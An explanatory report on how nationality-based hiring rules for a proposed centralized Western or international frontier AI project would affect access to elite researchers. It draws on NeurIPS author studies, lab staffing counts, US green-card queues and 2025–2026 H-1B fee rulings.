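# Citizenship of elite AI researchers and the cost of excluding them by nationality

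## What would a citizenship rule for an AI project decide?

A handful of companies, known as frontier labs, build the most capable AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Much of the frontier AI research workforce in the United States comes from abroad, and people educated in China are one of the two largest groups in that workforce. Since 2023, several researchers and a commission that reports to the US Congress have proposed combining this work in a single project under one government or several. Whoever sets up such a project must decide who may work on it. Citizenship is an obvious criterion, and a US directive of June 2026 on Anthropic's models has already made the question practical.

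In a centralized frontier AI project, one organisation would train the most advanced models, and governments would sponsor and oversee it. The usual goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can, and then superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Researchers would not have to become government employees. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, expected in *Situational Awareness* (2024) something closer to a defence contract, with the labs, the big cloud companies and the government in a joint venture. The research group Forethought guessed in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* that centralizing would probably do net harm because it concentrates power, but said it was very uncertain.

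Much of the safety case for a single project is that it could get far enough ahead of its rivals to slow down. Aschenbrenner wrote of using some of that lead to work on safety problems. A pause would help little without people who can do alignment research, the technical work of making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend and detecting when they do not. Aschenbrenner put the core team of the whole project at "a few hundred researchers". On a team of 300, a rule that excluded one person in five would remove 60, some of whom may have no close substitute.

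Excluding researchers by nationality would do even more harm if one project had a monopoly. Today, a researcher rejected by one company can apply to a competitor. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that only one institution in the world be allowed to develop advanced AI. Anyone it turned away would have no other frontier model to work on.

The argument for excluding people by nationality rests on the risk of espionage. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists. Current and former lab researchers told Harris and Harris that some single algorithmic insights could let a rival train frontier models ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could pass such an insight to another in a ten-minute conversation. Securing the computers does not prevent that kind of leak, so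 planners consider restricting who can work on the project. Harris and Harris acknowledge that this puts security in direct conflict with depth of talent.

### Three kinds of project

A US-led project is one that the United States runs alone. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission officially proposed one on 19 November 2024. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* is a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. The two specific steps under that recommendation concern multiyear contracts and priority access to supplies, not staffing.

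Aschenbrenner's version, from June of that year, gives more detail on the conditions for staff. The core team would move to a secure site and accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. These conditions would apply to staff of every nationality. Aschenbrenner also wanted a coalition to back the project, including Britain (because Google DeepMind is based in London), Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries, so the plan already has some features of the next type.

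An allied-only project is one that the United States runs with its allies. The most detailed recent design is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (26 January 2026), which models the project on Intelsat, the satellite consortium of the 1960s. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to pass most decisions alone. The largest decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders. Members would ban frontier training runs outside the project.

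Forethought gives foreign talent as one reason for Washington to share control. Researchers elsewhere may not want to help build AGI that a single country will dominate, and their governments could threaten to forbid their citizens to work on US-based AI projects. Most discussion of nationality rules assumes that the host country does the excluding, but the home country can do it too.

The label "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory, covers several different plans. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses it for a partnership of the US government, its allies and Western AI companies, and rejects a joint US-China project as "neither feasible nor desirable". In early 2025, the think tank CFG's *Building CERN for AI* proposed a European body whose founders would include Britain, Switzerland and Canada but not the United States. *A Blueprint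 for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that mid-sized powers pool their resources without the United States or China.

A joint project is one whose members include China. MAGIC was an early form, since its signatories would have had to enforce a worldwide moratorium on everyone else. The current version appears in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a July paper on how countries might one day relax an agreed halt to frontier development. One option is a single global project, with everyone else still bound by the original limits. The paper builds on *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher and colleagues, in which the United States and China lead the coalition. According to the July paper, the project would need perhaps unprecedented coordination between states, and if it succeeded,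 it could become powerful relative to any single member.

In the same month, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a different plan for cooperating with China, in which a verified US-China slowdown would let several companies in several countries continue their work more slowly. Each company would keep its own staff, so no one would have to decide on a single hiring rule.

Forethought's design would also let an allied-only project become a joint one. China would be invited to join as a non-founding member, and Taiwan is left off the list of founders partly to make China more likely to accept. If China joined, any hiring rule written for an allied-only project would need rewriting.

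### Four rules, applied to five people

Which states own a project and who may work on it are separate decisions. CFG would restrict full membership to trusted countries but wants no nationality test for staff. EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing venture, imposed nationality requirements on its hiring, and CFG says a CERN for AI "cannot afford to do the same". On the American side, Harris and Harris take the Chinese threat very seriously but still want the project to vet, clear and hire top researchers from other countries. They suggest expanding the Limited Access Authorization, a scheme that helps US national laboratories take on foreign talent.

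Four rules cover most of the possibilities:

- Under an open rule, anyone may join after individual vetting, whatever their citizenship.
- A listed-country rule bars nationals of named countries, such as China, and lets everyone else apply and go through vetting.
- A US-person rule borrows a category from export law. It admits US citizens, permanent residents (holders of a "green card") and protected persons such as refugees. Everyone else is a foreign person.
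- A citizens-only rule admits citizens of the host country, or of the member countries if there are several.

The table applies the rules to five invented researchers. "In" means the person may apply and go through vetting, but isn't guaranteed a job. The listed-country column assumes China is on the list and the rule makes no exception for green-card holders. The last column uses Forethought's nine founding members.

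| Researcher | Open | Listed-country | US-person | Citizens-only, US-led project | Citizens-only, allied-only project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US-born citizen | In | In | In | In | In |
| Naturalized US citizen born in China | In | In | In | In | In |
| PRC national with a green card | In | Out | In | Out | Out |
| Indian national on a US work visa | In | In | Out | Out | Out |
| British national working in London | In | In | Out | Out | In |

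The listed-country and US-person rules exclude different people, so the rules do not get steadily stricter from left to right. The listed-country rule bars the PRC national and admits the Indian and the Briton, while the US-person rule admits the PRC national and bars the other two. A government worried specifically about China would get an odd result from a US-person rule, because it admits a Chinese citizen with permanent residence and bars a British citizen without it.

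The US-person rule also depends on an arbitrary feature of immigration law. The United States caps each country's share of employment-based green cards at 7%, so applicants from India and China wait for years. The Indian researcher in the table may have worked in California for a decade and still count as a foreign person, while a colleague from a small country who was hired the same week could have become a US person long ago.

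All four rules would admit the naturalized citizen. Chinese law does not recognise dual nationality, so this person is normally no longer a PRC national and a listed-country rule would not exclude them. Yet Harris and Harris report that the Chinese state puts pressure on ethnic Chinese abroad, including some US citizens, through their relatives and property in China. If they are right, none of the four rules can address this part of the risk that motivates them. Individual vetting can at least check for such pressure, and the kind they have in mind covers where a person's family lives, a full travel history and continuous monitoring of communications. An open rule with vetting like that is not lax and might turn away a fair number of the people whom a listed-country rule would bar.

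For the Briton in London, the type of project matters more than the rule. A citizens-only rule would exclude this person from a US-led project but admit them to an allied-only one. The same rule would admit the PRC national to a joint project, because China would be a member. It would exclude the Indian researcher from any project that India had not joined.

### Birthplace, degree, citizenship and workplace

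Discussions of "Chinese researchers" in American AI often conflate four facts: where people were born, where they earned their first degree, what citizenship they hold now and where they work. The last two can change, and often do for people who move abroad to study.

The naturalized citizen in the table might have been born in China and studied in Beijing before a doctorate and a job in California. A study that sorts people by first degree would count her under China, even though she is an American citizen and a listed-country rule would not put her at risk. The PRC national with a green card would be at risk from that rule, but the same study would count that person under the United States if they had moved there at 18 and taken a first degree at an American university.

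Careful writers mix up these categories too. The summary of Harris and Harris's report describes a large fraction of frontier researchers in American labs as Chinese nationals, which is a claim about citizenship. The personnel section quotes one unnamed senior researcher in support, who put the "foreign born" share at well over 50% but gave no figure for Chinese nationals, calling their share "pretty high". The same pages also discuss pressure on ethnic Chinese, a category that matches none of the four facts.

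Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, distinguishes between "PRC nationals", "PRC-born" professionals and "PRC-origin" workers, groups that a citizenship rule would affect differently. PRC nationals, who are all Chinese citizens, made up nearly a quarter of the foreign science and engineering graduates working in the United States in 2023 under an extension of their student visas. PRC-born professionals made up 12% of approved workers on the H-1B, the main skilled-work visa, in the 2023 fiscal year, but this group can include somebody born in Shanghai who now holds a Canadian passport. PRC-origin workers with a college education number more than 750,000, including many who have become US citizens and whom no citizenship rule would affect.

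A rule would use citizenship because it is a legal status that an employer can check in minutes from a passport or an immigration file, and export law already classifies people by it. Country of first degree would be a poor legal test because it would bar an American who got that degree in Beijing and admit a Chinese citizen who got it in Boston.

Researchers who study the workforce from outside can't see citizenship directly, because scientists don't print their nationality on their papers. Scientists do list their universities on web pages and CVs, so the main studies look at people with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a selective AI conference, and use the country of each person's undergraduate degree as the country of origin. This is a reasonable stand-in, since most people take a first degree in the country where they grew up, but it doesn't show whether their citizenship has changed since.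 Surnames would be worse, because a family name common in China is also common in Singapore and Taiwan, and among Americans whose great-grandparents emigrated.

The number of researchers a rule would bar depends heavily on the missing information about citizenship and immigration status, as an invented example shows. Imagine 100 researchers in the United States who grew up in China and took their first degrees there. Thirty have become US citizens, 30 hold green cards and 40 are on temporary visas. A study based on degrees would count all 100 as being of Chinese origin. A listed-country rule would bar 70 of them, and a US-person rule would bar 40. A citizens-only rule in a US-led project would bar the same 70 as the listed-country rule, plus Indians, Britons and everyone else without US citizenship. If the split were instead 60 citizens, 20 green card holders and 20 visa holders, the listed-country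 and citizens-only rules would each bar 40 of the 100 and the US-person rule would bar 20, but the study would still count 100.

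## Where were top AI researchers educated, and where do they work?

*America's Got AI Talent* (2020), from the Paulson Institute's think tank MacroPolo, began the main series of studies of NeurIPS authors with the 2019 conference. MacroPolo repeated the work for the 2022 conference in *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) and closed in 2025. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China then covered the 2025 conference in the next edition, *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Carnegie Endowment, September 2026). The Economist separately counted the 2025 authors.

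The researchers draw a set of authors from the list of accepted papers. They look up each author's first-degree university, graduate school and current employer, then count the authors by country of first degree and by country of work.

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that MacroPolo traced the education and careers of 675 authors in 2019. Sheehan had worked on that original study. Ma and Yang covered 10,280 of the 25,677 authors who together wrote 5,823 papers. They used researchers' self-reported career histories on OpenReview, the platform that handles NeurIPS submissions. AI coding tools helped process these histories, and people checked the results, according to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026).

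All these studies call their subjects "elite" or "top-tier", which MacroPolo equates with roughly the top 20% of the field. The 20% is the conference's acceptance rate, which was 21.6% in 2019 and 25.6% in 2022. Because the conference ranks papers rather than researchers, a first-year doctoral student who is fifth of eight authors counts as much as the head of the laboratory.

### Three rounds of the count

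The table has two columns for the 2022 conference because the Carnegie Endowment's figures for that year differ somewhat from MacroPolo's. "China-educated" means the person earned an undergraduate degree in China.

| | 2019, MacroPolo | 2022, MacroPolo | 2022, Carnegie Endowment | 2025, Carnegie Endowment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% | 46% | 57% |
| First degree in the US | 20% | 18% | 20% | 13% |
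| Working in the US | 59% | 42% | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 27% | 41% |
| China-educated authors who work in China | 34% | not published | 57% | 69% |
| China-educated share of US-based authors | 27% | 38% | 32% | 36% |

The 18% comes from a news summary by OODA Loop. The last two figures in the bottom row are calculated from the head counts in *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026), a report on the Carnegie study in the Korean business daily Herald Economy (헤럴드경제).

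In six years, the share of these authors educated in China rose from under a third to more than half. The Economist's count is 51%, a little lower than the Carnegie Endowment's, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026). In The Economist's count, Tsinghua University supplied 4% of the authors, and MIT, the leading American university on the list, supplied 1%. Together, the two counts put China's share in 2025 at roughly between half and three-fifths.

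Where these authors work has changed even more. In 2019 the United States employed more than five times as many of them as China did, but by 2025 China employed more. The Economist's figure for China is again slightly lower, at 37%, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. In both counts, close to 70% of China-educated authors now work in China, about double the 2019 share. Ma attributes this partly to visa restrictions and partly to Chinese AI companies. In The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Ma described these companies' pay as "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's.

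The number of top AI researchers working in the United States can grow even as the American share falls. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and about four times as many in 2025. If the number of authors grew at the same rate, the number working in the United States more than doubled over those six years, while the number working in China grew roughly fifteenfold. The United States also still gains far more researchers than it loses. Herald Economy reports that in the 2025 sample, 2,300 authors with foreign first degrees worked in the United States, while 155 with American first degrees worked abroad. By the same measure, China lost 1,847 authors and gained 118.

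### Who works in the United States

A US-led project would recruit first from people already in the country, so the mix of US-based authors matters more here than the world totals.

In 2019, 31% of them had taken a first degree in the United States and 27% in China, with India and Europe at 11% each. MacroPolo's sample included only about 400 US-based authors, so either of the two larger shares could easily be off by four or five percentage points, and it isn't certain which group was bigger. By 2022 the China-educated share had reached 38%, according to a Paulson Institute figure cited in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. MacroPolo put the two groups' combined share at 75%, which leaves 37% for the US-educated. The 2025 head counts give 36% China-educated and 35% US-educated, so the two groups have been practically level since 2022.

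On the Carnegie Endowment's figures, the China-educated share rose from 32% in 2022 to 36% in 2025. MacroPolo's figure for 2022 is 38%, so comparing it with Carnegie's for 2025 would wrongly suggest a fall. Small differences in counting rules could explain why the two 2022 figures disagree. For example, MacroPolo's 2019 breakdown of US institutions classed people by where their employer had its headquarters, but its tracing of where China-educated authors had gone used the place where each person worked. A researcher at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would be counted under the US by the first rule and under China by the second. I would trust comparisons within one producer's series more than comparisons between producers.

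About two-thirds of US-based authors took their first degree abroad (69% in 2019, 63% in 2022 and 65% in 2025). Authors educated in China have partly replaced those educated in other foreign countries, whose share of the US-based total fell from 42% in 2019 to about 30% in 2025. In 2025, 36% had first degrees from China. A listed-country rule aimed at China would affect those in this group who are still PRC nationals. A US-person or citizens-only rule would also affect some of the authors educated in other foreign countries.

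### How many work in allied countries

An allied-only project could also recruit abroad. The Economist ranked countries by where lead authors on 2025 papers work, and *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, reproduced the top ten. The lead author is listed first and usually did most of the work.

| Country of work | Lead authors, 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| China | 2,152 |
| United States | 1,810 |
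| South Korea | 244 |
| Britain | 230 |
| Germany | 210 |
| Singapore | 157 |
| Canada | 140 |
| Switzerland | 129 |
| France | 103 |
| Australia | 86 |

Six of these countries are formal US allies: South Korea, Britain, Germany, Canada, France and Australia. Lead authors there account for 1,013 of the 5,823 accepted papers, or 17%. Adding Singapore and Switzerland, which are friendly but not treaty allies, brings the total to 1,299, or 22%. Japan, the Netherlands and other allies below tenth place would add a little more. The allied share is therefore between a fifth and a quarter of the world total, depending on who counts as an ally. The Carnegie head counts are consistent with this, since 25% of all the authors traced work outside both the United States and China, some of them in countries that no allied project would include.

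Forethought would have eight countries join the United States as founders. Five of them are in the top ten, with 910 lead authors in total. The other three (Japan, the Netherlands and New Zealand) are outside the top ten, so each must have fewer than 86. Together, the eight countries would enlarge the American pool by at least half but less than two-thirds. That is a substantial gain, but it counts people by where they work, and many researchers in London or Toronto are citizens of countries outside the group.

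A tally of all authors, not only lead authors, gives similar proportions. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists 12,046 author entries for China, 9,058 for the United States and 4,286 for the five partner countries just mentioned. This tally is not independent of The Economist's ranking, because MUFG names Paper Copilot among the ranking's sources. It must also count authors with several papers more than once, because the entries for the eight countries listed add up to more than the conference's total number of authors.

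### What conference papers miss

NeurIPS papers are a poor measure of who works at the most secretive companies. Some of Harris and Harris's interviewees believed an algorithmic insight was worth a tenfold gain in efficiency, and a company that believes this will not present the insight at a conference. The Carnegie Endowment's workplace rankings are consistent with such secrecy. Google ranked first in 2022, and Microsoft and Meta were also in the top ten. By 2025 Google was the only company left in the top ten, in seventh place. This is weak evidence, because growth at universities could have produced the same result without any new secrecy. Still, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears in the top ten in either year, although a centralized project would want their staff more than almost anyone else's.

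Google's rank also varies by study. It is seventh in the Carnegie study, third in Paper Copilot's list and second in an analysis by the research group AI World that KrASIA cites. One reason may be that many authors now work for both a university and a company. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025), the AI World analysis of all the accepted papers, counted every active affiliation for this reason. A study that assigns each person a single employer has to leave out the other, and may undercount researchers in industry.

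Chinese numbers, by contrast, are probably too high. A paper at a leading conference can help a Chinese student earn a degree or a young academic get promoted, while an engineer at an American lab may gain little by publishing. The Chinese group is also younger. City AM reports that nearly half of China's AI researchers are still in education, against around 30% in the West. So some of the 41% who work in China are students whom no project would hire for several years. The same is true of some US-based authors, because MacroPolo and its successors count graduate students as working where they study.

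KrASIA reports that NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions in 2025, or about one in four. That is about four times as many papers as in 2019, at nearly the same acceptance rate, so NeurIPS authors are probably less rare than they were then. If the field has also grown fourfold, the "top 20%" label may still hold, but the group is now so large that belonging to it is weaker evidence that someone could lead a frontier project.

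The 2025 sample may also be unrepresentative, because Ma and Yang traced only the 40% of authors whose education and career they could reconstruct in full. If researchers in one country fill in their OpenReview profiles more carefully than others do, the sample will overstate that country's share. For workplaces, there is some reassurance in the fact that the lead-author count and the Carnegie sample both show China ahead of the United States by 19%. There is no equally direct check for first degrees, on which the Carnegie Endowment and The Economist differ by six points.

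The studies sometimes treat the country of a researcher's first degree as their citizenship. MacroPolo says that 42% of top-tier researchers in 2022 were "foreign nationals" working in another country, but the data show only that they worked outside the country of their first degree. The same problem affects MacroPolo's 2020 estimate that if the United States revoked the visas and immigration status of every researcher who originated in China, it would lose 29% of its top-tier researchers and its lead over China would shrink by two-thirds. That estimate removes everyone with a Chinese first degree, including those who had become US citizens and had no visa to revoke. It is better read as an upper limit on the direct loss from a listed-country rule in 2019.

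### The top 2% and the top 20%

Most NeurIPS authors will never be candidates for a project with a core team of a few hundred, so the people at the very top of the field matter more to it than the average author does. Applying the Carnegie shares to all 25,677 authors gives about 8,800 in the United States, and a team of 300 would take roughly one in thirty of them.

The American position has been stronger in more selective groups of researchers. MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), a pilot study of the 2018 conference, looked separately at the 113 researchers whose papers were chosen for oral presentation, which it treated as the top 1%. Ten of them, or 9%, were Chinese-born, and all ten worked at or were about to join US institutions. About a quarter of the researchers with other accepted papers were Chinese-born, and a third of those worked at Chinese institutions. The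 estimate for this larger group is rough, because MacroPolo extrapolated it from 69 people picked from a list of authors with Chinese surnames. The 2022 edition used a random sample instead.

In that edition, the United States was again far ahead as a workplace for the most elite researchers, by then defined as the top 2%. Its lead over China was narrower among the top 20%, at 42% to 28%. China has far more active AI researchers overall, with 51,000 to the United States' 14,000, according to figures from the research-data company Digital Science cited by 凤凰网.

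It is less clear whether the United States still has its advantage at the very top. Its share of the top 20% has fallen by eight to twelve points since 2022, and its share of the top 2% may have fallen too. There is little evidence for 2025. Praas and colleagues note that researchers from Alibaba's Qwen team, Princeton and the University of Washington led the three best papers, but three papers, one of them Chinese, are far too few to settle the question. Anyone relying on the 2022 result to plan an American project would be assuming that the top 2% move more slowly than the rest of the field. That might be true, since established researchers have jobs and families that keep them in place, but nobody has shown it for the years since 2022.

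### An unrelated "Version 3.0"

Two works are presented as the third edition of MacroPolo's tracker. One, a 2026 study that the Carnegie Endowment calls "AI Talent v3.0", continues MacroPolo's series. The other, *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, is labelled "Version 3.0" on a website called MacroPolo Archive, and its figures are wrong by a wide margin.

A policy writer in a hurry could quote the website in good faith as MacroPolo's latest work. MacroPolo had closed, and the website uses its name and the title of its best-known project. The home page, *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, lists an article whose title is the subtitle of MacroPolo's 2020 study, and says that major newspapers and government agencies have cited the site's research. It describes itself as an independent research platform only further down the page.

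This "Version 3.0" reports that US institutions employ 59% of all elite researchers and that 38% of authors at NeurIPS 2024 took a first degree in China. It reports that 72% of that group work in the United States and only 11% work in China. Multiplying 38% by 11% shows that about 4% of all authors were educated in China and work there. Very few people educated elsewhere work in China (118 of 4,174 in the Carnegie sample), so the share of all authors working in China would be under 5%. For that to be right, the share would have had to fall from 28% in 2022 to that level in 2024 and then jump to about 40% in 2025.

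The description of the method is also inconsistent. According to the site, it identified every author at the conference and found 4,622 people, but NeurIPS accepted 3,587 papers that year. That is 1.3 authors per paper, compared with 4.4 at the 2025 conference. The home page also gives the Chinese-educated share as 47%, not 38%.

Three of the numbers match real statistics about something else. MacroPolo found that 59% of authors were at US institutions in 2019 and 11% worked in China. In 2022, 38% of US-based authors had been educated in China, compared with 47% of all authors. Someone may have copied real figures and mislabeled them, but the site has no data that would confirm this.

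The errors would badly distort a decision about citizenship rules. Taken together, the site's figures imply that 46% of researchers at US institutions were educated in China, ten points above the Carnegie figure. More than two-thirds of China-educated authors already work in China, but the site's figures suggest that it keeps hardly any of its graduates, so that an American ban would give it a research workforce it lacks.

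## Who works in the US frontier labs, and how many are citizens?

No frontier lab publishes the citizenship of its research staff. The labs have the information because US law requires every employer to check a new hire's right to work, and the standard form separates citizens, permanent residents and people with temporary permission. Large companies also report the race and sex of their workforce to the government, but not their citizenship. Citizenship can't be inferred from race, since a category like "Asian" includes both third-generation Californians and people who arrived from Shanghai last year.

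Outsiders have to rely on four partial counts, two covering Meta, one covering OpenAI and one covering leading researchers across the US. All four record where people were born or studied, so estimating citizenship from them requires working out how far foreign researchers have progressed through the US immigration system.

### Four partial counts

In June 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, named 11 researchers who were joining the company's new superintelligence lab. The New York Times article *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reported that all 11 were immigrants educated in other countries and that seven were born in China. The names come from a company memo, so they are reliable, but the group is tiny. Even if Meta had picked the 11 at random from a larger workforce, the share of that workforce born in China could plausibly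 be anywhere from about 31% to 89%.

Meta's hires were also a selective group. *Meta's new hires offer a peek into superintelligence plans* (Jones, 2025) found that OpenAI had supplied the most hires, followed by Google and its DeepMind unit. Rival labs had already recruited these people, and Meta paid heavily to move them, so they provide some evidence about the industry's most sought-after researchers but very little about the average one.

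A longer list of 44 names later appeared on social media. NDTV's *Names Of 44 People In Meta's Superintelligence Team Revealed* describes the post, whose author credited an anonymous Meta employee. According to the post, half of the 44 were from China, about 75% had doctorates and 70% were researchers. About 40% had come from OpenAI, 20% from DeepMind and 15% from the data company Scale. Meta has not confirmed the list. NDTV does not define "from China", which could refer to place of birth, place of first degree or a guess based on surname. The 44 probably include the first 11 hires, which would leave only 33 new names.

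The Economist looked at a much bigger group, the 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, and found that 15% (about 72 people) had a degree from a Chinese institution. This is better evidence about a whole frontier team, because the 483 weren't chosen for being the most expensive researchers on the market. But it covers one model at one company, and it counts only degrees from Chinese institutions, not those from other foreign countries.

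The fourth count comes from *Voices of Innovation*, published in 2023 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. CSET ranked US-based researchers on their AI papers from 2010 to 2021, separately by number of papers, by citations and by h-index, which combines the two. It took the top 100 from each ranking, 217 people after removing duplicates, and read their CVs, LinkedIn profiles and official biographies. At least 152 (70%) were foreign-born or foreign-educated. China was the most common origin, with 50 people, followed by India with 14, Britain with 10 and Taiwan with nine.

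The analysts say "at least" 70% because they left people out of the foreign group when they couldn't establish their backgrounds. But the category is broad, and could include an American who took a master's degree in Britain. CSET makes no claim about anyone's immigration status.

Its sample also looks quite different from a frontier lab's staff. About 74% of the 217 were mainly at universities when they published the work, and most were over 45 or already retired. The 100 most-cited authors are closer to the people a lab would want, since 61 of them worked in industry, and 69 of the 100 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. So the result doesn't seem to depend much on the professors in the sample. It is also close to the two-thirds of US-based NeurIPS authors with foreign first degrees.

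### Why 15% and 50% can both be accurate

The GPT-5 count puts the Chinese share of one frontier team at 15%, while the leaked Meta list puts the share of another at 50%.

Part of the gap could come from definitions. People born in China who took all their degrees in America would be missing from The Economist's 15% but could easily count as "from China" on Meta's list. If 25 of 100 people on a team were born in China and ten of those had left before university, counting by degrees instead of birthplace would lower the Chinese share from 25% to 15%.

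Selection probably explains most of the remaining difference. A list of 483 contributors is likely to include many engineers and other staff alongside the senior research scientists, while Meta wanted a few dozen specialists. Both figures can be correct. If 40% of Meta's 44 came from OpenAI, and half of those were from China, that is about nine of 18 people. OpenAI had about 72 GPT-5 contributors with Chinese degrees, so Meta could have hired nine people like them and hardly changed OpenAI's percentage.

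A centralized project's core team of a few hundred would be several times larger than Meta's group and probably more selective than the GPT-5 list, so neither number quite applies to it. Its Chinese-educated share could plausibly be anywhere between 15% and 50%. The best single figure is still the 36% among US-based conference authors, mainly because that sample is much larger and uses one definition throughout.

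The focus on China can also lead readers to overlook researchers from other countries, who made up two-thirds of the foreign group in CSET's study (102 of 152). Kraus (2025) points out in *Trump’s Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* that six of the eight authors who introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, were born outside the United States. OpenAI's original research team of nine included people who had lived in Israel, Canada, Hong Kong, Slovakia, the Netherlands and Poland.

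### From a student visa to a passport

Most foreign AI researchers in American industry come to the US as students. In an earlier study of 2,000 recent AI PhD graduates from US universities, CSET found that around 90% of the international graduates took a job in the US and more than 80% stayed for at least five years. The stay rate was above 90% for graduates from China, India, Iran and Taiwan and around 75% for Europeans.

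A graduate on a student visa can first work under Optional Practical Training, which lasts up to three years for people with science and engineering degrees. The employer then usually applies for an H-1B visa, which normally lasts up to six years. Some researchers qualify instead for an O-1, a visa for people of extraordinary ability that has no annual cap. Meanwhile, the employer can sponsor the researcher for a green card. The researcher can normally apply for citizenship five years after receiving it.

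Only the last two steps matter under the rules a project might adopt. Getting a green card matters under a US-person rule, and getting citizenship matters under the listed-country and citizens-only rules.

H-1B numbers are therefore a poor measure of how many researchers are foreign nationals. Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* estimates that H-1B holders make up 4.3% of the US AI workforce. This figure is not comparable to the much larger foreign-educated share of conference authors, because it covers AI jobs of every kind, not only elite research, and counts only H-1Bs subject to the annual cap. It leaves out university researchers, whose employers are exempt from the cap, as well as recent graduates on practical training and anyone with an O-1 or a green card.

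### Why Indian and Chinese researchers wait longest

Each country is limited to 7% of employment-based green cards, regardless of its population. Countries that send few skilled workers never reach the limit, but India and China have far more applicants than it allows, so their nationals have to wait.

The limit is based on country of birth, not citizenship, so someone born in Delhi who has become a Canadian citizen still waits in the Indian queue.

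CSET found that Chinese AI professionals in the EB-2 green card category, for people with advanced degrees or exceptional ability, had to wait about four years, and that this had not changed in a decade. The wait for Indians grew from at least four years for applicants whose cases came up in November 2010 to at least 11 years for those whose cases came up in November 2022. The Cato Institute projects a 54-year wait for Indians who entered the EB-2 and EB-3 queues in 2018.

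Suppose three people finish doctorates at the same American university in 2026 and their employers sponsor them a year later. The one born in Germany might have a green card by 2029 and could apply for citizenship in 2034. The one born in China would get a green card in 2031, after a four-year wait, and could apply in 2036. The one born in India would get a green card in 2038 and could apply in 2043 if the wait were 11 years, but would not get the green card until 2077 if it were 50.

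The best researchers can often get a green card sooner through EB-1, a separate category for people of extraordinary ability and outstanding professors and researchers. Its queues are usually shorter, and an author with several well-cited papers has a decent chance of qualifying. Researchers who marry US citizens avoid the country limits. The $1 million Gold Card promises a faster decision on a green card but may not help much. Kraus notes that Indian and Chinese buyers might still wait years under the same limits.

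Eligible people do not always become citizens, either. China does not recognise dual nationality, so a Chinese citizen who settles abroad and voluntarily takes another nationality automatically loses the Chinese one. Someone with elderly parents in Chengdu may prefer to keep a green card and a Chinese passport for decades. India does not allow dual citizenship, but it offers most former citizens a lifelong right to live and work there. China offers nothing as generous, which gives Chinese researchers an extra reason to keep a green card rather than become US citizens.

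### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 President Trump ordered a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, which had cost employers between $2,000 and $5,000. The order mattered less to AI research than the amount suggests. Reuters' *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026) reports that it did not apply to renewals or to people already in the country on student visas. Economic Innovation Group found that nearly four in five new H-1B holders in AI had completed their education at American universities, so employers could probably avoid the fee for most of them. A lab would have to pay it for a researcher recruited directly from London, Toronto or Beijing.

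Courts have since blocked the $100,000 H-1B visa fee twice. On 8 June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin ruled for the 20 states that had challenged it, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026). He held that the fee was a tax Congress had never authorized, and on 24 July an appeals court in Boston refused to put the ruling on hold, according to Raymond's *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* (2026). Trump still extended the order for another year in September. Around the start of October a judge in California also blocked the fee, according to IANS's *Second US judge blocks $100,000 H-1B fee* (2026). That judge ruled instead that the agencies had broken rulemaking procedures, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*.

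The government can try to repair that defect. *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026), a Bureaucracy Times blog post, describes a Department of Homeland Security proposal to impose a $103,265 charge through the ordinary process of notice and public comment. If the department adopts the rule, opponents could still argue that only Congress can impose the charge.

The two best-known independent labs applied for more H-1B workers while the fee was in force. Business Today, citing a Business Insider analysis of federal labour data, compared certified applications in the second quarter of fiscal 2026 with those in the same quarter a year earlier.

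| Company | Q2, fiscal 2025 | Q2, fiscal 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 20 | 63 | +215% |
| Anthropic | 10 | 59 | +490% |
| Nvidia | 641 | 765 | +19% |

Over the same period, Google's applications fell by 64%, Amazon's by 30%, Microsoft's by 20% and Meta's by 3%. Raghu Shivakumar, a recruiter quoted by Business Today, called the fee "a rounding error" for a top AI firm compared with the cost of missing the right researcher.

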